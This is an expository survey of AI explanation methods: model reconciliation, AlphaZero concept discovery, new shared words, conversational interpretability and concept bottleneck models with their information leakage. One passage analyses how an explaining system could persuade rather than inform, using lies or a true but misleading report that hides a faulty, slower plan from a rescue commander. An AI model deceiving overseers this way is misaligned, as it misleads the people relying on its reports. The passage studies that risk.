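The rescue robot's model already contains facts such as "rubble blocks the corridor". A neural network or a game simulator may contain only numbers that describe each state, and copying those numbers into a person's model would explain nothing. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also developed model reconciliation, addressed this problem in *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) by letting the listener supply the vocabulary.

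The person lists the concepts they think matter, and each concept gets a classifier trained on examples of states with and without it. The person then proposes an alternative to the system's plan. The system runs the alternative in its own model and finds that it fails, or that it works but is worse than the original plan. The system still has to express the reason in the person's concepts.

One test used *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids a rolling skull and collects a key. The system plans to jump over the skull, and the person asks why the character can't just walk left. In the system's model, walking left fails at that point. The possible reasons are all the concepts absent from that state, such as "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left". The system samples nearby states and tries walking left in each. If the move succeeds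 when one of these concepts is absent, the system rules out that concept as a requirement. For example, it rules out "holding the key" once the character walks left without the key. "No skull on the left" is not ruled out, so the system explains that the character can walk left only when there is no skull on the left.

If the alternative plan works but costs more, the system looks for the concepts that raise its cost. In a modified version of the game, the character could attack the skull. The system explained that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500, whereas its own plan cost 20 in total.

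When the search rules out every concept, the system reports that the person's vocabulary is too small to explain the failure, which helps keep it from forcing an unfamiliar reason into familiar words. The system can also wrongly accept a concept that tends to be present when the action works but isn't necessary for it. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from people's own concepts could easily feed their confirmation bias, so the system calculates how probable each explanation is, allowing for mistakes by the classifiers. In one *Montezuma's Revenge* case, it gave the right explanation a probability of only about 0.51. The concept was present in most states, so its presence whenever the move succeeded was weak evidence that the move required it. The calculation also assumed that the concepts occurred independently, which real concepts seldom do.

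The researchers then compared these explanations with simpler ones. In 19 of 20 responses in one experiment, participants preferred an explanation that gave the missing requirement to a shorter message that only identified the failed action. When the explanation concerned cost, 16 of 20 responses showed a preference for one that used concepts over a list of what each step cost.

Preferences may not reflect understanding, so in another experiment people played a version of *Sokoban*, a game about pushing a box to a target. They weren't told that they had to turn on a switch before the box would move. Whenever they broke this rule, they got an explanation and had to start again. One group received the missing requirement in words, and the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen an AI player would attend to. The 23 people who received the explanation in words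 finished in 44 seconds on average, and the 25 who saw saliency maps took 134.

The gap is large, but the comparison favored the explanation in concepts, which included the rule that the switch had to be on, while the saliency map only highlighted the switch. The researchers also discarded 12 of the original 60 responses because those participants had not reported looking at the explanation. The experiment measured how well people learned the game, not how well they could predict an AI player's choices.

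The method's post-hoc explanations describe the model that the system plans with rather than the computation that chose the plan. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the system plans soundly with that model. If a network instead picked its move from learned habit, "a skull is on the left" could be true of the game and still be an unfaithful explanation of the move.

### Teaching a concept the listener lacks

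When the listener's vocabulary is too small, the system or its developers have to teach a new concept, which someone must first find. The probes in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* could find only concepts that people had already labelled. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their chess study, describes a search that needs no human labels.

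AlphaZero chooses a move by searching possible continuations, which produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates as worse. Schut and colleagues reasoned that a concept behind the preference should be more strongly present along the preferred line. They looked for a direction v in activation space for which v·z⁺ is greater than v·z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activation for a position on the preferred line and z⁻ is its activation at the same depth on a worse one. They also compared the preferred line with alternatives that branched off one or more moves later, which makes a direction less likely to fit by chance. Of the directions that met these conditions, they chose the sparsest, roughly the one that uses the fewest neurons. To find concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

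Many such directions represent things that people already know, or nothing useful. To screen for novelty, the researchers gathered the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and from grandmasters' games. In two of the later layers, the activations for AlphaZero's games varied along more independent directions than those for grandmasters' games. The researchers searched those layers and kept concepts that depended on the extra variation. They also tested whether each concept could be taught by training another AI player on positions that illustrated it. They dropped the concept if that player didn't improve faster than it would have with a random direction.

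In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king. Most players would capture with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to recover, but it is the only way to keep White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found it hard to name the concept without oversimplifying it, and their closest description was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

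The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally tried to solve new positions. In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44.

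The percentages are consistent with tests of only 12 to 16 positions, and if so, the smallest gain is one more correct answer. The study also compared each player only with their own earlier score, so some of the improvement could have come from learning what kind of answer to expect, for instance that a quiet regrouping move is often right when an attack looks tempting. Schut and colleagues also note that many of the concepts combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual human principles, and suggest that AlphaZero may differ from people mainly in which concepts it associates with which positions. The grandmasters may therefore have learned when to apply ideas they already had, which is easier than learning a new one.

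### Giving new concepts a name

The grandmasters learned from examples without needing a name for what they had learned. That may not work in other fields, where few people can infer a pattern from a handful of cases and there may be nobody who knows the right answer. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines need new shared words, or neologisms. Words such as "fork" and "pin" let chess players discuss a game quickly, without describing each pattern from scratch.

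Hewitt and colleagues give several reasons for preferring words to other kinds of description. A useful word applies to many cases but still excludes most things, so it sits between a complete account of the network's arithmetic and a vague summary of its behaviour. Words also combine, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". An unfamiliar name is also a reminder that the concept may be unfamiliar. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. It became known as the sentiment neuron, but Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine.

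Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any new concept with a longer phrase made of existing words, though they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. This is a good reason to think new words would help, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their title, that people can't understand AI with the vocabulary they have.

They also tried the idea on a language model. They added new words to its vocabulary and used examples of better and worse responses to train only the embeddings of those words, which are the lists of numbers the model stores for them. People could then use the new words in ordinary prompts. One word made the model follow limits on the length of its answers, and another made its answers more varied.

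Both words convey human concepts to the machine. A third word, "good_M", was meant to work in the other direction, by standing for the model's own notion of a good response. People can use it to ask for responses that the model rates highly and study what they have in common, but they still have to work out what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They argue that a new word can succeed only if it is close enough to what the listener already knows that they could learn it with help. When a model responds to a new word as intended, people gain more control over the model, but showing that they have learned one of its concepts would require testing them, as in the chess study.

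### Explaining through conversation

A language model could also learn what its listener knows by talking to them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes conversations in which the model builds a picture of the user and uses it to help the user understand the model. The paper calls this agentic interpretability and contrasts it with methods that inspect a network's internals. If a radiologist asked about an unfamiliar bone texture, the model might first compare it with textures she knows, then give her a few X-rays to sort and use her mistakes to decide what to explain next.

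Model reconciliation assumes that the developers write down the listener's model in advance and that the listener supplies a list of concepts. Neither is necessary when a language model estimates what the listener believes. But that estimate is somewhere in the language model's activations, rather than in a list that someone can check.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the conversational approach sacrifices some completeness, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety questions about models that might be deceptive. The approach relies on a cooperative model. It is also hard to evaluate, because the person's replies determine what the model explains next. Two people talking to the same model receive different explanations, and a good result may owe more to the person's ability to learn than to the quality of the explanation. Kim and colleagues discuss possible solutions and substitute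 measures, but they mainly argue for a research programme rather than show that the approach works.

### When the estimate is wrong, or the aim is to persuade

All of these designs depend on knowing something about the listener, and a mistake about the listener can make a true explanation fail. Suppose a firefighter has already told the rescue commander about a collapsed wall, but the robot's estimate of the commander's map still shows the wall intact. The robot reports that rubble blocks the main corridor, which it calculates is a complete explanation. The commander, who knows the wall is down, now thinks the garage is the fastest route and may order the robot into a dead end.

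The two-statement explanation, which also covers the rubble in the garage, would have prevented this. It still works if the listener knows more of the listed differences than the robot assumed. Neither explanation helps with a false belief that isn't on the list. If the commander wrongly remembers a tunnel under the building, for example, the robot has no reason to mention that there isn't one.

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has the person's model in the same format as its own, although they say that in practice the robot would have to learn that model. They suggest that future systems could consider several possible models of the person and narrow them down through dialogue. Sreedharan and colleagues treat the listener's model as empty apart from its vocabulary. This avoids false assumptions about the listener's beliefs, but it means the explanation is mostly not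 tailored to the listener. Letting the listener ask questions seems a better safeguard than either approach, since a commander who asked "why not the garage?" would expose the robot's mistake immediately.

The other danger is that a system could use an accurate estimate of the listener's model to persuade. Model reconciliation aims to make a plan look optimal to the listener, and a lie can do that as well as the truth. Chakraborti and colleagues exclude lies by allowing only changes to the listener's model that agree with the robot's own. They note that without this rule, the robot could deceive the person with explanations that are false in its own model.

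The rule still permits explanations that are true but misleading. Suppose the garage in the example is clear, so the best route takes 5 minutes, but a fault in the robot's planner sends the robot on the 9-minute detour. If the robot reports only that rubble blocks the main corridor, the detour looks best on the commander's map. The report is true, but it hides the fact that the plan is 4 minutes slower than necessary. The formal definition excludes this case because it requires the plan to be optimal in the robot's own model, but the commander can't tell from the explanation whether the plan meets that requirement.

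A better model of the listener helps a system predict which explanations will inform people, but also which ones they will accept, so it doesn't solve this problem. The human simulator in the diamond vault mainly needs such a model. People's ratings can't show whether an explanation is informative or merely persuasive, since both kinds would earn high ratings. Developers can learn more by testing whether listeners correctly predict the system's behaviour in new cases. The chess study came close to this when it scored the grandmasters against AlphaZero's choices in positions they had not seen before. Even so, a system could teach people a rule that fits its behaviour in every case they test but fails in others.

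## How does a network predict through named concepts, and what does it lose?

In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network computes values for a list of named concepts, and the second part predicts the answer from those values alone. Researchers had built such systems to recognise faces and animals by 2009, but networks trained directly from input to answer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and gave it its current name. Its results were encouraging, but later researchers found that concept values often carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the lists of concepts people write are seldom sufficient for the task.

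### Two steps and two losses

Koh and colleagues start from an ordinary network and resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept. In the knee network, the first part, g, computes the concept values ĉ = g(x) from the X-ray x, and the second part, f, computes the grade ŷ = f(ĉ) from those values. Each training example has an X-ray, the concept values c that a radiologist recorded, and the correct grade y. After training, the network needs only the X-ray to predict the grade.

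Training reduces two losses. The concept loss L_C measures how far ĉ is from c, and the task loss L_Y measures how far ŷ is from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- **Independent training.** g learns to predict the concepts from X-rays, while f separately learns to predict the grade from the radiologist's recorded values. The two parts work together only after training.
- **Sequential training.** g learns first. f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's mistakes.
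- **Joint training.** Both parts learn at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C. A large λ gives priority to accurate concepts. With λ near zero, the network is an ordinary one, and nothing ties its neurons to their names.

Suppose the network scores three concepts from 0 to 3. For one X-ray it computes 1.0 for a narrowed joint gap, 2.5 for bone spurs and 1.0 for calcification. If f is a weighted sum with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the grade is

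ŷ = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.6,

which rounds to 2. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image. She sets that score to 0, and the network recomputes the grade as 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6, which rounds to 1. Setting a concept's value by hand in this way is called an intervention.

An intervention tests how a concept affects the network's prediction, which may differ from how the thing it names affects the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the network's value for swelling could still make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not improve the arthritis.

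### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets. The first had 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts and a four-level arthritis grade. The second had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee errors below are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 3, which measure typical error but give large mistakes extra weight.

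| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. But the bottleneck networks had also learned from concept labels, which the ordinary network never received. When Koh and colleagues trained another unconstrained network to predict the concepts as a side task, it misidentified 16.2 per cent of the birds. Against that fairer baseline, the joint bottleneck was 3.7 points less accurate, and the other two were about 8 points less accurate.

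The knee task suits the design unusually well because radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade, whereas no similar rule defines a bird species by 112 attributes.

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the values recorded in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independent bottleneck did best because its second part had learned from recorded values. A joint bottleneck with too small a λ got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected, because its neurons didn't match the concepts they were named after closely enough.

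Interventions also helped with identifying birds, though a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. That result is optimistic because the researchers had cleaned up the labels by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was recorded as having them. A corrected value therefore revealed information about the species as well as the bird in the photograph.

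The bottlenecks were also more accurate than the ordinary network when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted pictures of each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, while the bottlenecks misidentified between 48 and 50 per cent. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds in training and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

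A later test shows how much a bottleneck can help when the concepts define the answer. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify images of completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The networks could leave boards unclassified, with a target of 99 per cent accuracy on the rest. The standard bottleneck classified 80 per cent of the boards and the ordinary network 3 per cent. The dataset had only 1,000 boards, so the ordinary network had very few examples from which to learn the rules of Sudoku, while the concept labels gave the bottleneck most of those rules.

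Small detector errors also add up, because the bottleneck needs every concept. If each of the 27 detectors is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one detector will be wrong on about 24 per cent of boards (1 − 0.99²⁷). If each is wrong 3 per cent of the time, that rises to 56 per cent. Skirzyński and colleagues saw a similar effect when they lowered the image resolution. Each detector became only a few points less accurate, but the bottleneck could judge only 59 per cent of the boards.

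### How unnamed information gets through

A concept variable leaks when it carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Joint training encourages this. Suppose a faint bone texture predicts arthritis but isn't on the list of concepts. If the network adds 0.2 to the bone-spur score whenever the texture is present, the grade becomes more accurate and the concept loss hardly changes. A radiologist who reads the score as a measure of spurs will not know that part of it reflects the texture.

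*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage formally. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the network's variable for it and Y the answer. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The variable leaks information about the task if I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), that is, if it carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. It can also leak information about another concept on the list. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that leakage between concepts may help a network by letting one variable compensate for errors in another.

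The problem can also occur without joint training, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a bottleneck sequentially with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on a set of handwritten digits that contained no fours or fives. The second part of the network then had to judge whether each digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second part should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

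The information came through the exact probability, called a soft value, that the network uses to express a concept. That probability depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "four" and "not a four", so two images that are not fours can get different values. The second part of the network can learn to use those differences. In this dataset, the "is a four" score closely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even digits 86 per cent of the time.

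Leakage gets worse when a relevant concept is missing from the list. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities and asked whether at least two were positive. If you know the signs of only two, you can answer with certainty when they agree, but you have to guess when they disagree, which happens half the time. Knowing only those two signs gives an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the probability that a random "yes" example scores above a random "no" example. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999, so its variables must have carried information about the third.

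They then gave the network a spare neuron with no assigned meaning, hoping it would represent the missing concept and stop the named variables from leaking. The named variables still leaked, and the spare neuron didn't consistently represent the missing concept. Forcing the variables to be uncorrelated didn't stop the leakage either, because two variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

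Leakage matters most when people draw conclusions about the world from the network's weights. If a system for diagnosing Parkinson's disease gives great weight to "increased tremors", a doctor would naturally conclude that tremors are strongly associated with the disease in the data. But the weight may reflect other information that the tremor score contains.

### What it costs to stop leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part of the network. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested these "hard" values on artificial datasets whose concepts revealed nothing about the answer. With unrounded, or "soft", values, accuracy was high, which could only have been due to leakage. With hard values, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

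Hard values don't fully solve the problem, however. Eight yes-or-no values can form 256 patterns, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code, and a 0 or a 1 isn't guaranteed to represent the concept it is labeled with. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats networks with hard values as free of leakage by definition, because their concepts are learned without reference to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues were less confident, finding that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts could capture more about the digits than expected.

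Hard values can also reduce accuracy. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that independent training on hard concepts resists leakage much better but significantly reduces accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga tested bottlenecks on the bird photographs with shorter and shorter lists of concepts, and the versions that limited leakage lost the most accuracy. Some of the accuracy reported for bottleneck models therefore probably came from leakage.

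Another remedy is to limit how many concepts can contribute to a prediction. This matters most when the list of concepts is long. Suppose the network summarises an image as a vector a of n numbers. An ordinary final layer computes Ua. A bottleneck first computes concept scores Va, with one row of V per concept, and then the answer WVa. If V has n independent rows, there is always a W for which WV = U. With that W, the bottleneck gives exactly the same answers as the ordinary network, whatever concepts the rows of V are named after.

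*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which random words served as concepts almost as well as sensible ones, so it compares methods only when each uses the same number of concepts per prediction. To find that number, it multiplies each concept's score by its weight to get the concept's contribution to the answer, then counts how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95 per cent of the total. In the knee example, the contributions are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The first two make up only 94 per cent of the total, so the count is three.

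When De Santis and colleagues limited the average number of concepts to between three and five on the bird photographs, their method was more accurate with real concepts than with random words. With ten or more, real concepts and random words gave about the same accuracy. Even at low counts, networks with random words did much better than chance, so restricting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

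### When nobody has labelled the concepts

Few datasets have the concept labels that Koh and colleagues relied on. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on these models and found that 72 used the same bird photographs. Much of the evidence about the design therefore comes from one task with little practical importance.

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2023, reduce the labelling by starting from a trained network. Developers choose a few example images for each concept and find the direction in the network's activations that separates those examples from other images. They then measure new images along these directions and train a new final layer on the results. This produces a new predictor that predicts from the concepts, unlike the post-hoc explanations discussed earlier, which leave the original predictor in place.

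Label-free bottlenecks, from the same year, don't even need example images. A language model lists features that might distinguish the classes, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase matches a picture, replaces human labellers. This makes bottlenecks feasible for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. De Santis and colleagues compared such a bottleneck, limited to five concepts per prediction, with ordinary networks. The bottleneck classified 62 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76 per cent for the ordinary network, and 58 per cent of the bird photographs, against 77 per cent.

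Some of the features language models listed for photographs of skin lesions were useless, such as "medical report" and "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. Automatic labelling can also leak the correct class into the concept labels. One later method checked for each concept only in images of the classes it was supposed to describe, so learning a concept was almost the same as learning the class. De Santis and colleagues found that a network trained this way on random words came close to the ordinary network's accuracy, using fewer than two concepts per prediction. Accuracy with random words fell sharply when they checked every image for every concept.

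The most serious problem appears when people try to correct these networks. Skirzyński and colleagues generated images of two types of fictional robot, "Glorps" and "Drents", which differ in features such as head and foot shape. They wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, so they knew which concepts mattered. When CLIP labelled the concepts, a bottleneck classified 72 per cent of the robots correctly. Replacing every concept the network was uncertain about with its true value reduced accuracy to 54 per cent, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

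To find out why, they rounded the network's soft predictions to yes or no. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, even though no answer about any concept had changed. As in the experiment with digits, the network had been relying on the exact values between 0 and 1, which any intervention erased. They found the same drop on two real datasets. If a doctor entered a correct observation into a network like this, the diagnosis could get worse.

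Automating the corrections may not work well either. On concepts that the researchers had labelled themselves, a language model and a simulated expert were each right about 80 per cent of the time. The expert's corrections recovered 42 per cent of the accuracy that perfect corrections would have gained, but the language model's recovered only 11 per cent. The language model was no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept the network most often got wrong.

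### When the list is incomplete

Even accurate labels can't make up for a missing concept. In another experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues used concepts that a careful person might list after seeing a sample of the robots. The sample contained six of the ten kinds of foot, and each was a separate concept. A robot with one of the other four kinds was therefore labeled "no" for every foot concept, so the network couldn't record whether its feet were pointed or flat, one of several features that determined its type.

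An ordinary network classified 88 per cent of the test robots correctly. With the true list of concepts, the bottleneck classified 84.5 per cent correctly on its own and 92 per cent after corrections, so it outperformed the ordinary network only when corrected. With the incomplete list, it classified 78 per cent correctly on its own and 86 per cent after corrections. Nearly all of the remaining gap between the two lists came from robots with unfamiliar feet. The corrected bottleneck with the incomplete list classified about 77 per cent of those robots correctly and 92 per cent of the rest.

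Researchers have tried to make up for missing concepts by letting the network use information beyond the named ones. A concept embedding represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, and a scoring function converts the list into a probability that the concept is present. The list can also carry other information about the image. A residual channel, which many papers call a side channel, instead passes information r(x) from the image directly to the second part of the network, which then computes f(ĉ, r(x)) rather than f(ĉ).

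A residual channel can weaken interventions, as Koh and colleagues warned in 2020. Suppose the knee network has one, and the flaw that looked like a bone spur also causes this channel to add 1.0 to the grade, bringing it to 2.6. When the radiologist sets the spur score to 0, the grade falls to 1.6 rather than the 0.6 it would have been without the flaw, because the residual channel still adds 1.0.

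Espinosa Zarlenga nevertheless argues that some leakage is desirable. A network that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales" will do badly if it can use only the listed concepts, and real lists nearly always omit something. On this view, leakage is benign if it restores the lost accuracy and people can still improve the network's predictions by correcting its concepts. To achieve both, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the network to predict well even when all its concepts have been set to their true values.

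The robot results partly support this. With the incomplete list, a network with concept embeddings was right 86 per cent of the time before any corrections, 8 points better than the standard bottleneck. But perfect corrections raised this by only about 2 points, and the network never significantly outperformed the ordinary one. The embeddings did contain the missing information, since a probe trained on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet recovered the foot shape 99 per cent of the time. The second part of the network couldn't use this information because its training had not included feet of those kinds.

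Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that leakage can't be blamed for incomplete explanations, since an incomplete list of concepts can never fully explain a network's predictions. This seems too strong. If the second part of a network receives only hard values, anyone who knows those values and the weights can work out the prediction exactly, even when the prediction is wrong because a concept is missing. With leakage, the prediction depends partly on information they can't see. Developers who accept leakage gain accuracy, but they can no longer be sure that the named concepts account for the answer.

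Accuracy before corrections is also a poor guide to how useful a bottleneck will be. Skirzyński and colleagues tried preventing the robot network from treating knees as evidence against one type of robot, as a sensible person might do because knees appear in both types. The network could barely detect knees, so ignoring them made it more accurate on its own. But correcting every concept then improved its accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 without the restriction, so after correction it was less accurate than the unrestricted network.

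### When the concepts don't fit what the network learned

A missing concept can also distort the relations between the listed concepts. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by their distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, going deep underground brings them closer to both poles, so the two concepts seem to contradict each other until the person learns about depth.

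The researchers call a hidden concept frustrating when its relations to two known concepts conflict with the relation between those two. In simple cases, a concept is frustrating if multiplying the signs of the three correlations gives a negative result. In a collection of 28,000 news headlines labelled for sarcasm, positive and negative sentiment were negatively correlated with each other, but sentiment intensity was positively correlated with both. The product is negative, so intensity is frustrating for someone who thinks only in terms of positive and negative sentiment.

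A hidden concept reduces accuracy when it cancels part of the effect of a known one. Suppose a known concept and a hidden one have equal variance, each adds 1 to a score when it rises by 1, and their correlation is −0.5. When the known concept rises by 1, the hidden one falls by 0.5 on average, so the score rises by only 0.5. With a correlation of +0.5, the score would rise by 1.5. In 600 artificial datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that bottlenecks were less accurate when hidden concepts partly cancelled the effect of the known ones ("frustration") than when they reinforced it. Ordinary networks did about equally well in both cases, so the tasks were no harder. Frustration also made the bottlenecks worse at predicting the known concepts.

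Parisini and colleagues hope to detect when a list of concepts is incomplete by measuring frustration. They compare the directions of the known concepts in a network's activations with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, giving more weight to differences that affect an ordinary network's prediction. In two tasks, detecting sarcasm and telling gulls from terns, frustration fell when they added the missing concept to the bottleneck. The evidence is weak, since the p-value in both tasks was 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They also knew which concept was missing, so the tests don't show that the method could help someone discover a new one.

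Cagliyan and colleagues replace fixed lists of concepts with a caption bottleneck. A model that handles images and text writes several descriptions of each photograph, and software deletes any names of species or categories. A second model then predicts the answer from the text alone, so it can use any feature the captions mention. This method identified 77 per cent of the birds, 74 per cent of ImageNet photographs and 84 per cent of photographs in a set of 102 kinds of flower. Other recent bottlenecks reached 94 to 99 per cent on the flowers. The caption bottleneck may have done worse there because some differences between petals are hard to put into words.

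Cagliyan and colleagues describe this design as free of leakage by construction. That is true in that the second model never receives pixels and can't influence how the captions are written. But a captioning model that recognises a cardinal may describe it in the words people typically use for cardinals, even with the name removed, so the wording could still reveal more than the features it describes.

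Their test of interventions has a similar weakness. They added one phrase to each caption for the 20 bird species that the system most often got wrong, and accuracy rose from 42 to 56 per cent. The phrase was the most characteristic of the correct species, so choosing it required knowing the answer. The experiment shows that the system responds to its text, but a person who could see the bird without knowing its species might choose a less helpful phrase.

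De Santis and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Polytechnic University of Milan, instead take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations, then show OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate each dictionary entry and ten that don't, and have it name the difference. Because that name is only a guess, GPT-4.1 also labels up to about 1,000 images for each concept, and the researchers train a new concept layer on those labels. The autoencoder only has to supply useful candidates, so the method depends less on whether they are the network's true concepts. Naming and labelling cost about 16 US cents per concept, or a little over $400 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

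This is one of the clearer measurements of how much accuracy a bottleneck loses, because the new layers are added to the same network that serves as the baseline. With five concepts per prediction, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 73.7 per cent on birds, from 76.2 to 72.2 on ImageNet, and from 79.4 to 72.8 on skin lesions. Errors therefore rose by about 13 per cent on birds, 17 on ImageNet and 32 on skin lesions. The earlier bottlenecks in the comparison lost more accuracy. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis acknowledged that "black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours."

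Some other recent bottlenecks have higher scores. Cagliyan and colleagues list one that correctly identified 87 per cent of the birds and another that correctly classified 84 per cent of ImageNet photographs. These used different underlying networks, and without a matched baseline we can't tell how much accuracy was lost by predicting through concepts. The scores also don't control for leakage the way De Santis and colleagues tried to.

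The explanations from the MIT method are short enough to check. In one case, the network misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, mainly because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero produced the correct diagnosis. But people still can't read how the network gets from pixels to a concept. De Santis and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to check whether a bottleneck has learned the intended concept or something that tends to appear alongside it.

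## Can a large language model be built on named concepts?

A bird classifier chooses among 200 species, so a hundred or so concepts can cover much of what it needs. A language model has to continue any text on any subject, and nobody can list all the concepts that requires. Developers who build language models on named concepts therefore also let unnamed information reach the output. It is still unclear how much the output depends on the named concepts.

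### From classifying text to writing it

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) started with the easier task of classifying text. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews, and used software to score how closely each training text matched each concept. They then trained a language model to reproduce those scores and a final layer to predict the class from a weighted sum of them.

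On four datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, this model was 1 to 5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one. With a correction step, it was at most 0.6 points behind on two datasets and slightly ahead on the other two. The step set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had listed the concept for a class other than the text's correct one. If a positive review complained about prices, for example, the corrected data recorded "overpriced" as absent. The corrected concept labels therefore partly reveal the correct class, and some of the recovered accuracy may come from this leakage.

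To generate text, Sun and colleagues added a concept layer near the end of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The concepts were the datasets' categories, such as world, sport, business and technology news. So few concepts can't determine the next word, so the researchers also added a residual channel, a layer of neurons with no assigned meaning, beside the concept layer.

The model could then use only the unnamed neurons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small classifier to guess the concept from the unnamed layer, and trained that layer to make the classifier fail. They tested this by setting one concept to a high value and checking whether the model wrote about it. For the four kinds of news, it did so 85 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent without the extra training. For 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, the figures were 76 and 21 per cent. So putting named neurons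 between the input and the output doesn't by itself make a model depend on them.

The text was also less fluent on three of the four datasets. Sun and colleagues measured fluency with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, calculated by a separate copy of Llama 3. Perplexity rose from 6.6 to 13.0 for one set of reviews and from 12.5 to 18.3 for news, but fell from 41.5 to 37.6 for encyclopedia entries. They call the results similar to the ordinary model's because incoherent text can score around 500. Still, the doubling for the reviews means that the average token was about half as probable.

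### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs tried a far larger list of concepts and built it into the model from the start of training. The company has a commercial interest in the result. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that runs on Guide Labs' Steerling-8B model. Nearly all the evidence about that model comes from the company.

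Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

- **Nativeness.** The variables that an explanation cites are part of the computation that produces the output.
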